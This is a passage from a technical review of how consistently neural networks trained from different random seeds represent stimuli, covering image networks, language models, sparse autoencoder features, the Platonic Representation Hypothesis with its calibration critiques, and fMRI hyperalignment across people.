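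The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but it fits the results for All-CNN-C. A classifier has to give nearly the same output for very different photographs of dogs, so its later layers greatly shrink the distances between them. *L* is then large, and the outputs only weakly constrain how those photographs are arranged relative to one another.

### Dropout and training time

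If instances differ because the objective doesn't fully determine their geometry, an extra constraint during training should make them more alike. Mehrer and colleagues tried dropout, which silences a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. They trained ten instances at each of nine levels, from no dropout to silencing 80% of units. Consistency in the last layer peaked at 64.7%, with 60% dropout. Applying dropout during testing as well, and averaging ten RDMs for each instance, raised consistency to 67.8%, which left about a third of the variance unshared between instances.

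Part of the explanation is that dropout gathered the images of each class more tightly around their centre. Mehrer and colleagues measured this with a clustering index,

(across − within) / (across + within),

where "across" is the average distance between images of different classes and "within" is the average distance between images of the same class. When centres agree, tighter clusters make the whole RDM agree better. At 80% dropout the clusters were tighter still, but the consistency of the centres had dropped from 0.88 to 0.74, and overall consistency fell again. Without dropout, clustering and consistency had gone in *opposite* directions from layer to layer, with a correlation of −0.92. Since both change with depth, that correlation does not show that clustering causes the differences, and the dropout results suggest that it need not.

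Training longer made the instances less alike. The last layer's consistency was high after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. From about epoch 50 of 350, each instance's geometry stayed fairly stable, and the instances did not become more alike again.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, seem to report the opposite. They compared image networks of four architectures across seeds and found that the networks reached nearly all of their eventual alignment after one epoch. By the end of training, Procrustes alignment had risen above the level of untrained networks by an average of 145% in the first half of the layers and 494% in the second half.

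Most of the conflict comes from the studies' different starting points. Kapoor and colleagues' increase in similarity between networks happens between the random starting weights and the end of the first epoch, which is where Mehrer and colleagues' decline begins. The studies still disagree about later training, where Kapoor and colleagues find a plateau and Mehrer and colleagues find a fall. They used different measures and datasets, and one epoch of ImageNet contains over a million photographs, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Neither study supports the idea that approaching the same final solution to the task makes networks alike. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the early agreement to the statistics of the images and the constraints of the architecture, which all instances share from the start.

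### How far the answer depends on the measure

The 44% figure is specific to correlation distance. With straight-line distance, the same layer's consistency was 74% for single images and 95% for class centres. Straight-line distance also reflects how strongly a network responds to each image, and Mehrer and colleagues suggest that these differences in strength may mask finer differences between patterns. Correlation distance has a weakness too, since rotating a representation can change it. Subtracting each unit's average response before computing the RDMs reduces this problem, and it raised consistency slightly. Consistency fell considerably with depth with every distance measure they tried, including one that compared only the overall size of the responses.

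Kapoor and colleagues also found that alignment declined with depth, though it stayed above 0.5 even in deep layers. They used three measures that allow progressively less freedom: linear regression, Procrustes and one-to-one unit matching. Linear regression, which allows stretching and shearing, fit only modestly better than Procrustes, which allows rotation, so most of what two seeds have in common is a shared shape. On pictures unlike those in training, such as distorted or stylised ones, early layers stayed closely aligned, while deeper layers diverged more the further the pictures departed from the training set.

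Unit matching gave the lowest scores, but they were still well above chance. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether single units really correspond by applying a random rotation to one network before matching. Scores fell in every architecture, which would not happen if two seeds shared only an overall shape. In ResNet18, for example, scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it.

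A decade earlier, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had found that only some units recur across seeds. They trained four networks based on AlexNet, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and correlated the responses of their units over the whole ImageNet validation set. They paired each unit of one network with its most similar unit in another. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Average correlations were highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth of five. Pairing units by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

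Some units had no good match even though the other network probably represented the same thing. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might cover a range of human faces with six units and another with only five, so one of the six would go unmatched if each unit can be matched only once. They found that small groups of units in different networks often span the same subspace (the set of patterns that a group can produce) but divide it differently among individual units.

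The studies that followed used measures that ignore such divisions. According to Mehrer and colleagues, 2017 work using singular vector CCA found that networks diverged mainly in their intermediate layers. In 2018, projection-weighted CCA showed that similarity fell with depth, and in 2019 CKA matched layers across seeds most clearly in the early and middle layers. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, adds that the 2017 work found that lower layers stabilized early in training while higher layers kept changing.

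*Dogs aren't Cars* points out that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual stimuli, and that the categories dominate when the stimuli cover many of them. Its evidence comes from comparing different vision models, but the same reasoning applies to seeds. Two networks trained from different seeds could have high CKA because their class centres agree, even if they arrange the images within each class quite differently. The finding that image networks diverge with depth is therefore much more reliable than any single figure for how much they diverge.

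### Language models

Training a language model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public collection, adds 45 training runs to the existing Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The seed changes the order and grouping of the training text as well as the starting weights, so differences between runs can't be attributed to starting weights alone, as they can in Mehrer and colleagues' design.

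Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, on seven tasks such as identifying parts of speech, names and sentiment. The probes' scores followed similar paths in all seeds, rising mostly between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. This suggests that a simple classifier can read the same information from each network, though the geometry may still differ. The seeds' answers to multiple-choice questions were less alike, with agreement beyond chance of about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in training error and lower final accuracy.

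Using five of the ten seeds at each size, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the models' predictions through training. For each context they compared the probabilities *p* and *q* that two seeds give to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

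This is 0 when the two seeds make identical predictions and grows as they differ. It went through four phases:

| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Giving every token a similar probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use the context |
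| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Refining their use of context |

The models' average prediction error fell throughout, so in the third phase they were getting better at the task while becoming less alike. The smallest models were about as different from one another at the end of training as at the start. Predictions varied more between seeds for rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, than for common words and function words. These are differences in outputs, and internal geometry could change differently. Still, agreement between the image networks was also high early in training, before they had learned the harder parts of the task.

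Direct comparisons of geometry are scarcer. Nelson and colleagues aligned two seeds of the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and measured the remaining error as a fraction of the diameter of the representation. They did the same for two seeds of ResNet-18, an image network:

| Allowed alignment | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| Rotation, reflection and overall scale | 0.150 | 0.206 |
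| Any linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

Rotation removes much of the error that reordering leaves, and a general linear map removes only a little more. Kapoor and colleagues' image networks show the same pattern. The figures cover only one pair of seeds per model, so they can't show how much the errors vary or whether language models are generally more consistent than image networks.

The closest counterpart to Mehrer and colleagues' experiment is in Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. They trained ten instances of a two-layer transformer to predict the next word in a small artificial language, and ten more to judge whether its sentences were grammatical. The average correlation between RDMs from different seeds was 0.710 and 0.706 in the two layers for prediction, and 0.762 and 0.775 for grammatical judgement.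 The squared correlations are roughly 50% for prediction and 59% for judgement, not far above the last layer of All-CNN-C. Changing the objective had a much larger effect than changing the seed: the RDMs of a prediction model and a judgement model correlated at only about 0.08.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a much higher figure, but it compares the relations between each model's layers, not the layers themselves. For each of three seeds of a language model, the study computed the CKA between every pair of layers within the model, and these tables of scores correlated above 0.99 across seeds. Two models could have identical tables even if no layer of one resembled any layer of the other.

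### When only the sparse autoencoder's seed changes

Seeds also matter in a tool that researchers use to interpret networks. A sparse autoencoder takes an activity vector *x* from a trained model and learns to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each direction *dᵢ* is a feature, and most of the strengths *zᵢ* are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as percentages or legal citations. If researchers train two sparse autoencoders on the same model from different seeds, the model's representation and its geometry stay the same, so any differences between the autoencoders are in how they divide that representation into features.

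Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order shared only 42% of their features. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, comparing both the encoder directions, which detect features, and the decoder directions, which rebuild them. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

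The unshared features were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically generated description predicted well when it would be active. The second autoencoder had no similar feature. Even among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

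How much the learned features overlap between seeds depends on the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and fewer features active at once. They also found that autoencoders that penalised the total strength of their features were more stable across seeds than those that kept a fixed number of the strongest ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across five seeds of a dictionary with only 15 features.

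Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation in which stable features do exist. Assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, each present in some fraction *p* of inputs. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers every atomic feature for which

*p* ≥ *C* *T*(*m*)

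where *C* is a constant and *T*(*m*) is the sum of the fractions for all features less common than the *m*-th. Common features should therefore recur in every dictionary, while the rest may vary. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the features active most often were the ones all nine autoencoders shared. Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, by changing the size of the dictionary or the texts it learned from. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072, and dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59%. Neither test changes only the seed. The theorem also starts from the assumption that atomic features exist, and high match rates for common features are also what one would expect if autoencoders merely tended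 to divide the busiest parts of the activity in the same way.

The features that don't recur may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. But groups of them often covered subspaces that did recur across seeds. Each autoencoder divided these subspaces into different directions, much as Li and colleagues had found for the units of image networks.

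## Do representations grow more alike as networks get larger?

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, tested whether wider networks, which have more units in each layer, differ less between seeds. They trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, scaling the width of every layer by a factor between 0.25 and 7 for each group. Wider networks were more alike within their group, as measured by projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Groups whose members were more alike also classified test images more accurately, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and CCA distance. Width may explain both the similarity and the accuracy, because Mehrer and colleagues found that as networks of a fixed width trained, their similarity fell while their accuracy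 rose.

Kornblith and colleagues reported the same effect of width a year later using CKA. They compared ten networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, and similarity between networks of the same width approached 1 as the width grew. It did so at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones.

Morcos and colleagues suggested two reasons why larger networks might have more similar representations. A larger network is more likely to contain a small subnetwork whose starting weights happen to suit the task, so large networks may settle on the same solution more often. Alternatively, if each unit's responses are a random draw from one fixed distribution, as in the theory of infinitely wide networks, two layers with enough units will contain nearly the same set of responses. They also found that networks trained on correct labels had more similar later layers than networks that had memorised random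 labels. Learning something general about the images seemed to make networks more alike than just fitting the training set did.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of convergence. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the world, regardless of architecture, training data or modality (the type of data, such as text or images). The name refers to Plato's idea that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

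*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment by Huh and colleagues, who gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models. They measured mutual nearest neighbours with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. Even so, DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA language model shared only 13.5% of their neighbours, against about 1% by chance.

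This comparison is easy to confuse with the one between seeds. Two seeds of one network differ only through chance events in training, whereas a vision model and a language model share almost nothing except that their data describe the same world. If all capable models converged on a single representation, two seeds of a capable model would too. But agreement between seeds doesn't imply agreement between designs, since wide networks of one design could agree perfectly with one another and still differ from those of every other design.

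### How size inflates similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that larger models can get higher scores even when they have nothing in common. Suppose that two networks each have *d* units, that all the units vary independently with variance 1, and that we record their responses to *n* stimuli. The true covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is zero, but in a sample its square averages 1/(*n* − 1). CKA's numerator adds up *d*² of these squares. Each of the two factors in its denominator is about √*d* when *d* is well below *n*, so

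chance CKA ≈ (*d*²/(*n* − 1)) / *d* ≈ *d*/*n*

With 100 units and 1,000 stimuli, two unrelated networks would score about 0.1. In the models that Gröger and colleagues re-examined, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8. The formula fails at the upper end of that range, and real units do not vary independently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact average score over random pairings of the stimuli, √(*R*ₓ*R*ᵧ)/(*n* − 1), where *R* is the participation ratio of a layer's activity, its effective number of dimensions.

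The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap, by contrast, does not depend on network width. If two networks are unrelated, each one's list of the *k* nearest neighbours of a stimulus is a random choice from the other *n* − 1 stimuli. The two lists share *k*²/(*n* − 1) entries on average, and dividing by *k* gives a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1). With ten neighbours and 1,024 stimuli, this is 0.0098. Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level of RSA also stays near zero as width grows, so this bias does not cast doubt on Mehrer and colleagues' consistency figures.

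Width inflates CKA even when two networks share some signal. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which each network's activity mixes a common signal with independent noise and the true CKA is, say, 0.25. If the number of stimuli stays fixed while the width grows without limit, the measured CKA approaches 1. This happens because, with enough independent dimensions, all the stimuli are almost equally far apart in both networks, which makes the two sets of distances nearly identical.

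This bias would also produce a CKA that approaches 1 with width, which casts doubt on one of the early results about seeds. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which limits the inflation, but convolutional layers can have more units than that. Morcos and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to the bias because they drew the same number of filters (128) at random from the final layer of every network, so the chance level did not depend on width. However, they used projection-weighted CCA, which later failed Ding and colleagues' specificity test. It is therefore plausible that wider networks agree more across seeds, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

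Depth adds to the problem when researchers report only the highest-scoring pair of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so the top score tends to be higher for the deeper models by chance alone. In simulations with unrelated random data, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

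### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the chance level directly. They shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once and take the maximum again. They then put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the threshold *t* that only the top 5% exceed. The calibrated score is

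(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

where *s* is the real score, or 0 if *s* is below *t*. A perfect score remains 1.

In a hypothetical example with 19 shuffles, there are 20 scores including the real one, and the threshold is the 19th lowest. If the real score is the highest, the threshold is the highest shuffled score.

| | Two small models | Two large models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Highest CKA after shuffling | 0.20 | 0.50 |
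| Calibrated CKA | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Highest overlap after shuffling | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Calibrated overlap | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The large models have a higher CKA than the small ones, but their chance level is also higher, and after calibration their CKA is slightly lower. Neighbour overlap still rises with model size after calibration because its chance level is the same for large and small models.

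Gröger and colleagues recalculated the similarity of 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity and computed on a smaller set of models, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it barely changed (0.85 to 0.84). After calibration, every pair was still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the models do share some global structure, but there was much less evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

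A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby stimuli showed no agreement after calibration. The models agreed to some extent on which stimuli are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is weaker than the claim that whole geometries converge, because neighbourhoods can converge even if the rest of the geometry does not.

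### Is the difference about scale or distance?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why only neighbour overlap kept its trend.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all the stimuli with the least total length. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. After calibration, the score still generally rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

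You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log *a* − log *b*| / τ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is twice the other, the weight is 0.5 when τ is 1 and about 0.001 when τ is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the local score fell to 39.2% of its unweighted value and the global score to 34.9%. The increase with model size also flattened for both scores, which is more informative because any stricter test would lower the scores themselves. These results suggest that models group stimuli more similarly as they get larger, but there is much less evidence that the distances between stimuli converge.

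The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so spanning-tree overlap is mostly another measure of nearest neighbours. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links grows with model size.

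### What happens on larger test sets

Koepke and colleagues questioned whether the neighbours in the original experiment were close enough to be meaningful. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%, and two models may share a neighbour only because such a small collection contains nothing closer. With more images and captions, a car photograph's nearest neighbour in a vision model might show another car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbour in a language model might describe the same make of car.

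When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When *k* grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1%, the overlap between vision and language stayed about the same. Similarly, in a collection of a million, the advantage of stronger language models vanished at *k* = 10 but returned when *k* covered the nearest 1%. They concluded that the two modalities share coarse categories but not a common representation.

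Their figures for ImageNet photographs with long captions fit this only in part. Over all pairs of images, the RSA score between vision and language models was 51–58% of the score between two vision models. Within single classes it was 77–85%, although differences within a class are finer. For the class centres, vision and language models scored 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this comparison, vision and language models agree about as well within classes as between them, relative to two vision models.

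Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer language models. Models that outperformed the original study's best model on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not have the higher overlap that the trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. The researchers held the vision model fixed, which may itself limit how far the overlap can rise.

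Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change of scale, since a fixed *k* covers ever shorter distances as the collection grows. They measured this on sets of 256 to 16,384 images, and described each type of pair by the slope of log overlap against log set size. A slope of 0 means that the overlap does not change, and chance gives −1:

| Models compared | Median slope |
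|---|---|
| Two seeds of Pythia-410M | −0.01 |
| Two vision models | −0.21 |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 |

The change of scale was the same for all three, so it cannot by itself explain why vision and language models lose so much more of their overlap. The comparison between seeds needs separate treatment because, as the table shows, two seeds keep the same level of agreement at finer scales and different models do not. But every model in the seed pairs had 410 million parameters, so these pairs provide no evidence about the effect of size.

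### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions because they require different things to match. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. This ordering forms a lattice, a structure in which criteria can be stronger or weaker than one another but some are not comparable. One chain through it runs as follows, with the strongest at the top:

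| What must match | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The ideal case of the Platonic hypothesis |
| All distances, up to overall scale | A perfect CKA score |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | A perfect rank correlation between RDMs |
| Each stimulus's ranking of the others by distance | |
| Each stimulus's *k* nearest neighbours | The original evidence and the Aristotelian hypothesis |

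The order of all distances determines both a model's spanning tree and its neighbour lists, but two models can match on either one and differ on the other. The Platonic hypothesis thus claims that models are similar in the strictest sense, on the basis of evidence that they are similar in the weakest.

This doesn't explain why calibration removed the trend in CKA, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the procedure caused this. After shuffling, the highest CKA tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers with the highest real score. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real maximum, calibration can reverse a trend, as in the invented example above. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation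 only fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four model families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. These trends are fragile evidence for it, because two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The result also depended on how they prepared the activity. In the BLOOMZ family, omitting a step that limits extreme values changed the correlation between size and mid-depth CKA from 0.70 to −1.00.

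### What independently trained runs share

Shi and colleagues apply the same framework to seeds, asking which criteria two independent training runs will meet *reliably*, meaning in at least a set share of pairs, such as 90%. They answer this exactly for a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input *x* to *Ex* and rebuilds it as *WEx*, using weight matrices *E* and *W*. Replacing *E* with *VE* and *W* with *WV*⁻¹, for any invertible *V*, can stretch the representation but doesn't change the output. The data therefore cannot determine which *V* a run ends up with.

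The training procedure can. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference *EE*ᵀ − *W*ᵀ*W* keeps its starting value throughout training. At a solution, the decoder must undo whatever stretching the encoder does. If the encoder multiplies squared lengths along some direction by *ω*, the matching factor in the decoder is 1/*ω*, and so

*ω* − 1/*ω* = *λ*, which gives *ω* = (*λ* + √(*λ*² + 4))/2

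where *λ* is the starting imbalance along that direction. An imbalance of 1.5 gives *ω* = 2, and one of −1.5 gives *ω* = 0.5. The random starting weights thus leave a permanent mark on the geometry. Shi and colleagues prove that two such runs almost surely have a CKA below 1, and that more training data does not remove the difference.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the differences in geometry between runs that learn from the same data, because all the best solutions then have the same geometry. Forcing the decoder to mirror the encoder has the same effect, and small starting weights come close. Even without these, two runs that reach a best solution on the same data differ only by an invertible linear map, so CCA would score them as identical. In simulations with ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any sample size agreed closely on CKA, distances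 or neighbour lists. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably on all three with 4,096 or more training examples.

Trained image networks followed these predictions only in part. Shi and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a much larger collection of CIFAR-like images, and compared the nine inputs to each network's last linear layer. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and neighbour lists, as predicted. But all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbour lists without weight decay, where the predicted agreement was unreliable. Small starting weights worked less well than weight decay, although Shi and colleagues had expected them to work about as well.

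A second theorem, about contrastive learning, matched experiments less well. Contrastive learning trains a network to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones. According to the theorem, if two networks in a simplified model have different contrastive objectives and enough data, one network's distances become an increasing function of the other's, so both networks rank all distances in the same order. In networks trained on 500,000 images from CIFAR-5m, all 64 pairs with different objectives disagreed even on neighbour lists. An increasing function explained a median of only 15% of the mismatch that remained after the best linear fit between the two sets of distances.

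## How much does geometry differ between people?

Researchers can read every unit of a trained network without measurement noise, so any difference between two seeds is real. To study people, they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, and the same picture never evokes quite the same response twice. Two people's scans can differ because of noise, because similar responses lie at different places on the cortex, or because their geometry differs, meaning that the patterns for different stimuli are arranged differently relative to one another.

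### Location and arrangement

Suppose that three people watch a film that shows a face, then a street, then a dog, and that we record the same two voxels, by anatomical position, in each brain:

| Film moment | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Street | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Persons 1 and 2 have the same geometry and differ only in how their responses are distributed across the voxels. Person 1's first voxel responds strongly to the face and person 2's doesn't respond to it at all, but a quarter turn clockwise takes person 2's points exactly onto person 1's. In both people, the distances are 3.16 from face to street, 3 from face to dog and 1 from street to dog. Person 3 has a different geometry, with distances of 3.16, 1 and 3 for the same pairs. No rotation or reflection can take person 3's points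 onto person 1's, and their RDMs correlate at −0.38.

Brain regions that respond most strongly to one category of object, such as faces, sit near the same anatomical landmarks in most people. But their position can shift by millimetres or even centimetres, and their size and shape also vary (Feilong, Nastase and colleagues, 2018, *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture*). The voxel-by-voxel pattern within a region varies even more. Anatomical alignment, the standard way to compare brains, warps each brain until its folds match a template, but it leaves most of this finer variation in place.

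### Hyperalignment step by step

Hyperalignment matches people by their responses instead of their anatomy. Everyone watches the same film, which gives each person a table of responses with one row per time point and one column per voxel. (Many studies use vertices, points on a grid that covers the cortical surface, in place of voxels.) Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, describe the usual procedure:

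1. Take one person's table as the reference.
2. Rotate a second person's table to bring it as close as possible to the reference, using the Procrustes fit, and average the two.
3. Rotate each further person's table to the running average, updating the average each time.
4. Go through everyone again, rotating each original table to the template from the first pass. The new average is the common space.
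5. Compute one final rotation for each person into the common space.

If *Bᵢ* is person *i*'s table, *Rᵢ* that person's rotation and *N* the number of people, the result is a template

*M* = (1/*N*) Σ *BᵢRᵢ*, with each *Rᵢ* chosen to make ‖*BᵢRᵢ* − *M*‖ as small as possible.

Each column of *M* corresponds to a weighted sum of a person's voxels, with different weights for each person. The inverse rotation, *Rᵢ*ᵀ, maps a pattern from the common space onto that person's cortex. Researchers can therefore use one person's data to predict where and how strongly another person's brain will respond. They have since also used mappings of this kind as a standard for judging models.

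A rotation of the whole cortex could mix voxels from opposite ends of the brain. To prevent this, Van Uden and colleagues fitted a separate rotation within each of many overlapping discs of cortex, then added the rotations together. Each disc had a radius of 20 mm and contained about 610 vertices on average. A rotation has so many free weights that it can partly fit the noise, so researchers fit the rotations on one part of the film and test them on another.

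### Predicting one brain from others

A demanding test is to identify which moment of a film a person was watching, using only other people's responses as a guide. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, summarise results for anatomical alignment and two kinds of hyperalignment. Response hyperalignment is the procedure above. Connectivity hyperalignment instead matches how each location's activity correlates with activity elsewhere in the brain, so it can even use scans of people at rest. The figures are averages over small patches that cover the whole cortex:

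| Alignment | Film segments correctly identified | Correlation between people's RDMs |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 1.0% | 0.21 |
| Connectivity hyperalignment | 10.4% | 0.31 |
| Response hyperalignment | 13.7% | 0.32 |

Chance was below 0.1%, so anatomical alignment alone carried some information across people, and response hyperalignment raised the accuracy almost fourteenfold. These accuracies are averages, and regions differ widely. *An fMRI dataset in response to “The Grand Budapest Hotel”* reports the same kind of test with 15-second segments of another film. Accuracy after hyperalignment averaged 16.64% but reached 71.24% in the best patch.

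With hyperalignment, other people's data can also predict a person's brain responses better than that person's own data. Van Uden and colleagues scanned 18 people during about an hour of a nature documentary and labelled the animals, actions, objects and scenes in it. For each person, they trained two models to predict the response at each vertex from the meanings of the labels. One was trained on the person's own responses to three quarters of the film, and the other on the averaged responses of the other 17 people to the same material. With anatomical alignment, the group model blurred the fine detail of each person's cortical responses. With hyperalignment, it recovered that detail and predicted responses to the remaining quarter better than the person's own model did, probably because averaging 17 people removes much of the noise.

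The common space also works for material unlike the film used to build it. Haxby and colleagues report that after alignment on a film, classifiers trained on other people's data identified still images of faces, animals and objects at least as accurately as classifiers trained on the same person's data. Researchers can also map a person's face-selective regions without showing that person any of the usual test images, by projecting other people's maps through the common space. In some parts of visual cortex, the projected map correlates above 0.80 with the one measured directly.

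Haxby and colleagues conclude from such results that brains share information, meaning the relations among patterns, while the tuning of each small piece of cortex is idiosyncratic and secondary. The decoding results support this well for broad distinctions between film moments, but they don't establish that the relations are identical. A moment is identified correctly if its pattern is closer to the group's pattern for that moment than to the group's patterns for other moments, and this can be true for two people even if their distances differ noticeably.

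### What a rotation leaves in place

Because a rotation preserves distances, hyperaligning a single fixed region doesn't change anyone's RDM for that region or its correlation with other people's. Real differences in geometry therefore remain after hyperalignment, as person 3's would in the example.

Yet the table shows the correlation between people's RDMs rising from 0.21 to 0.32. Haxby and colleagues explain that these figures come from hyperalignment of the whole cortex, which combines many overlapping local rotations instead of rotating one fixed region. The combined mapping can move responses between a patch and nearby cortex, so that the patch's content is more similar across people. Part of the apparent difference in geometry at one anatomical spot was therefore a difference in location, and any comparison of RDMs after anatomical alignment alone can confuse the two.

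A relative of hyperalignment, the shared response model, does change the distances. It fixes a small number of dimensions *k* in advance and describes each person's table as

*Bᵢ* ≈ *SWᵢ*ᵀ

where *S* holds *k* responses at each time point, the same for everyone, and *Wᵢ* holds the *k* patterns on person *i*'s cortex through which those responses appear. Anything that does not fit into the *k* shared dimensions counts as error. According to Haxby and colleagues, this distorts each person's geometry but seems to filter out noise and reduce overfitting, and classification between people can improve substantially. For measuring individual differences it has an obvious drawback, since a distinction that only one person's brain makes will tend to end up in the error term along with the noise.

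After response hyperalignment, two people's RDMs correlate at only 0.32 on average. Squaring this gives a representational consistency of about 10%. The figure for the last layer of All-CNN-C is 44%, but the two aren't comparable, because the brain responses contain a great deal of measurement noise and the network's contain none.

### Telling differences from noise

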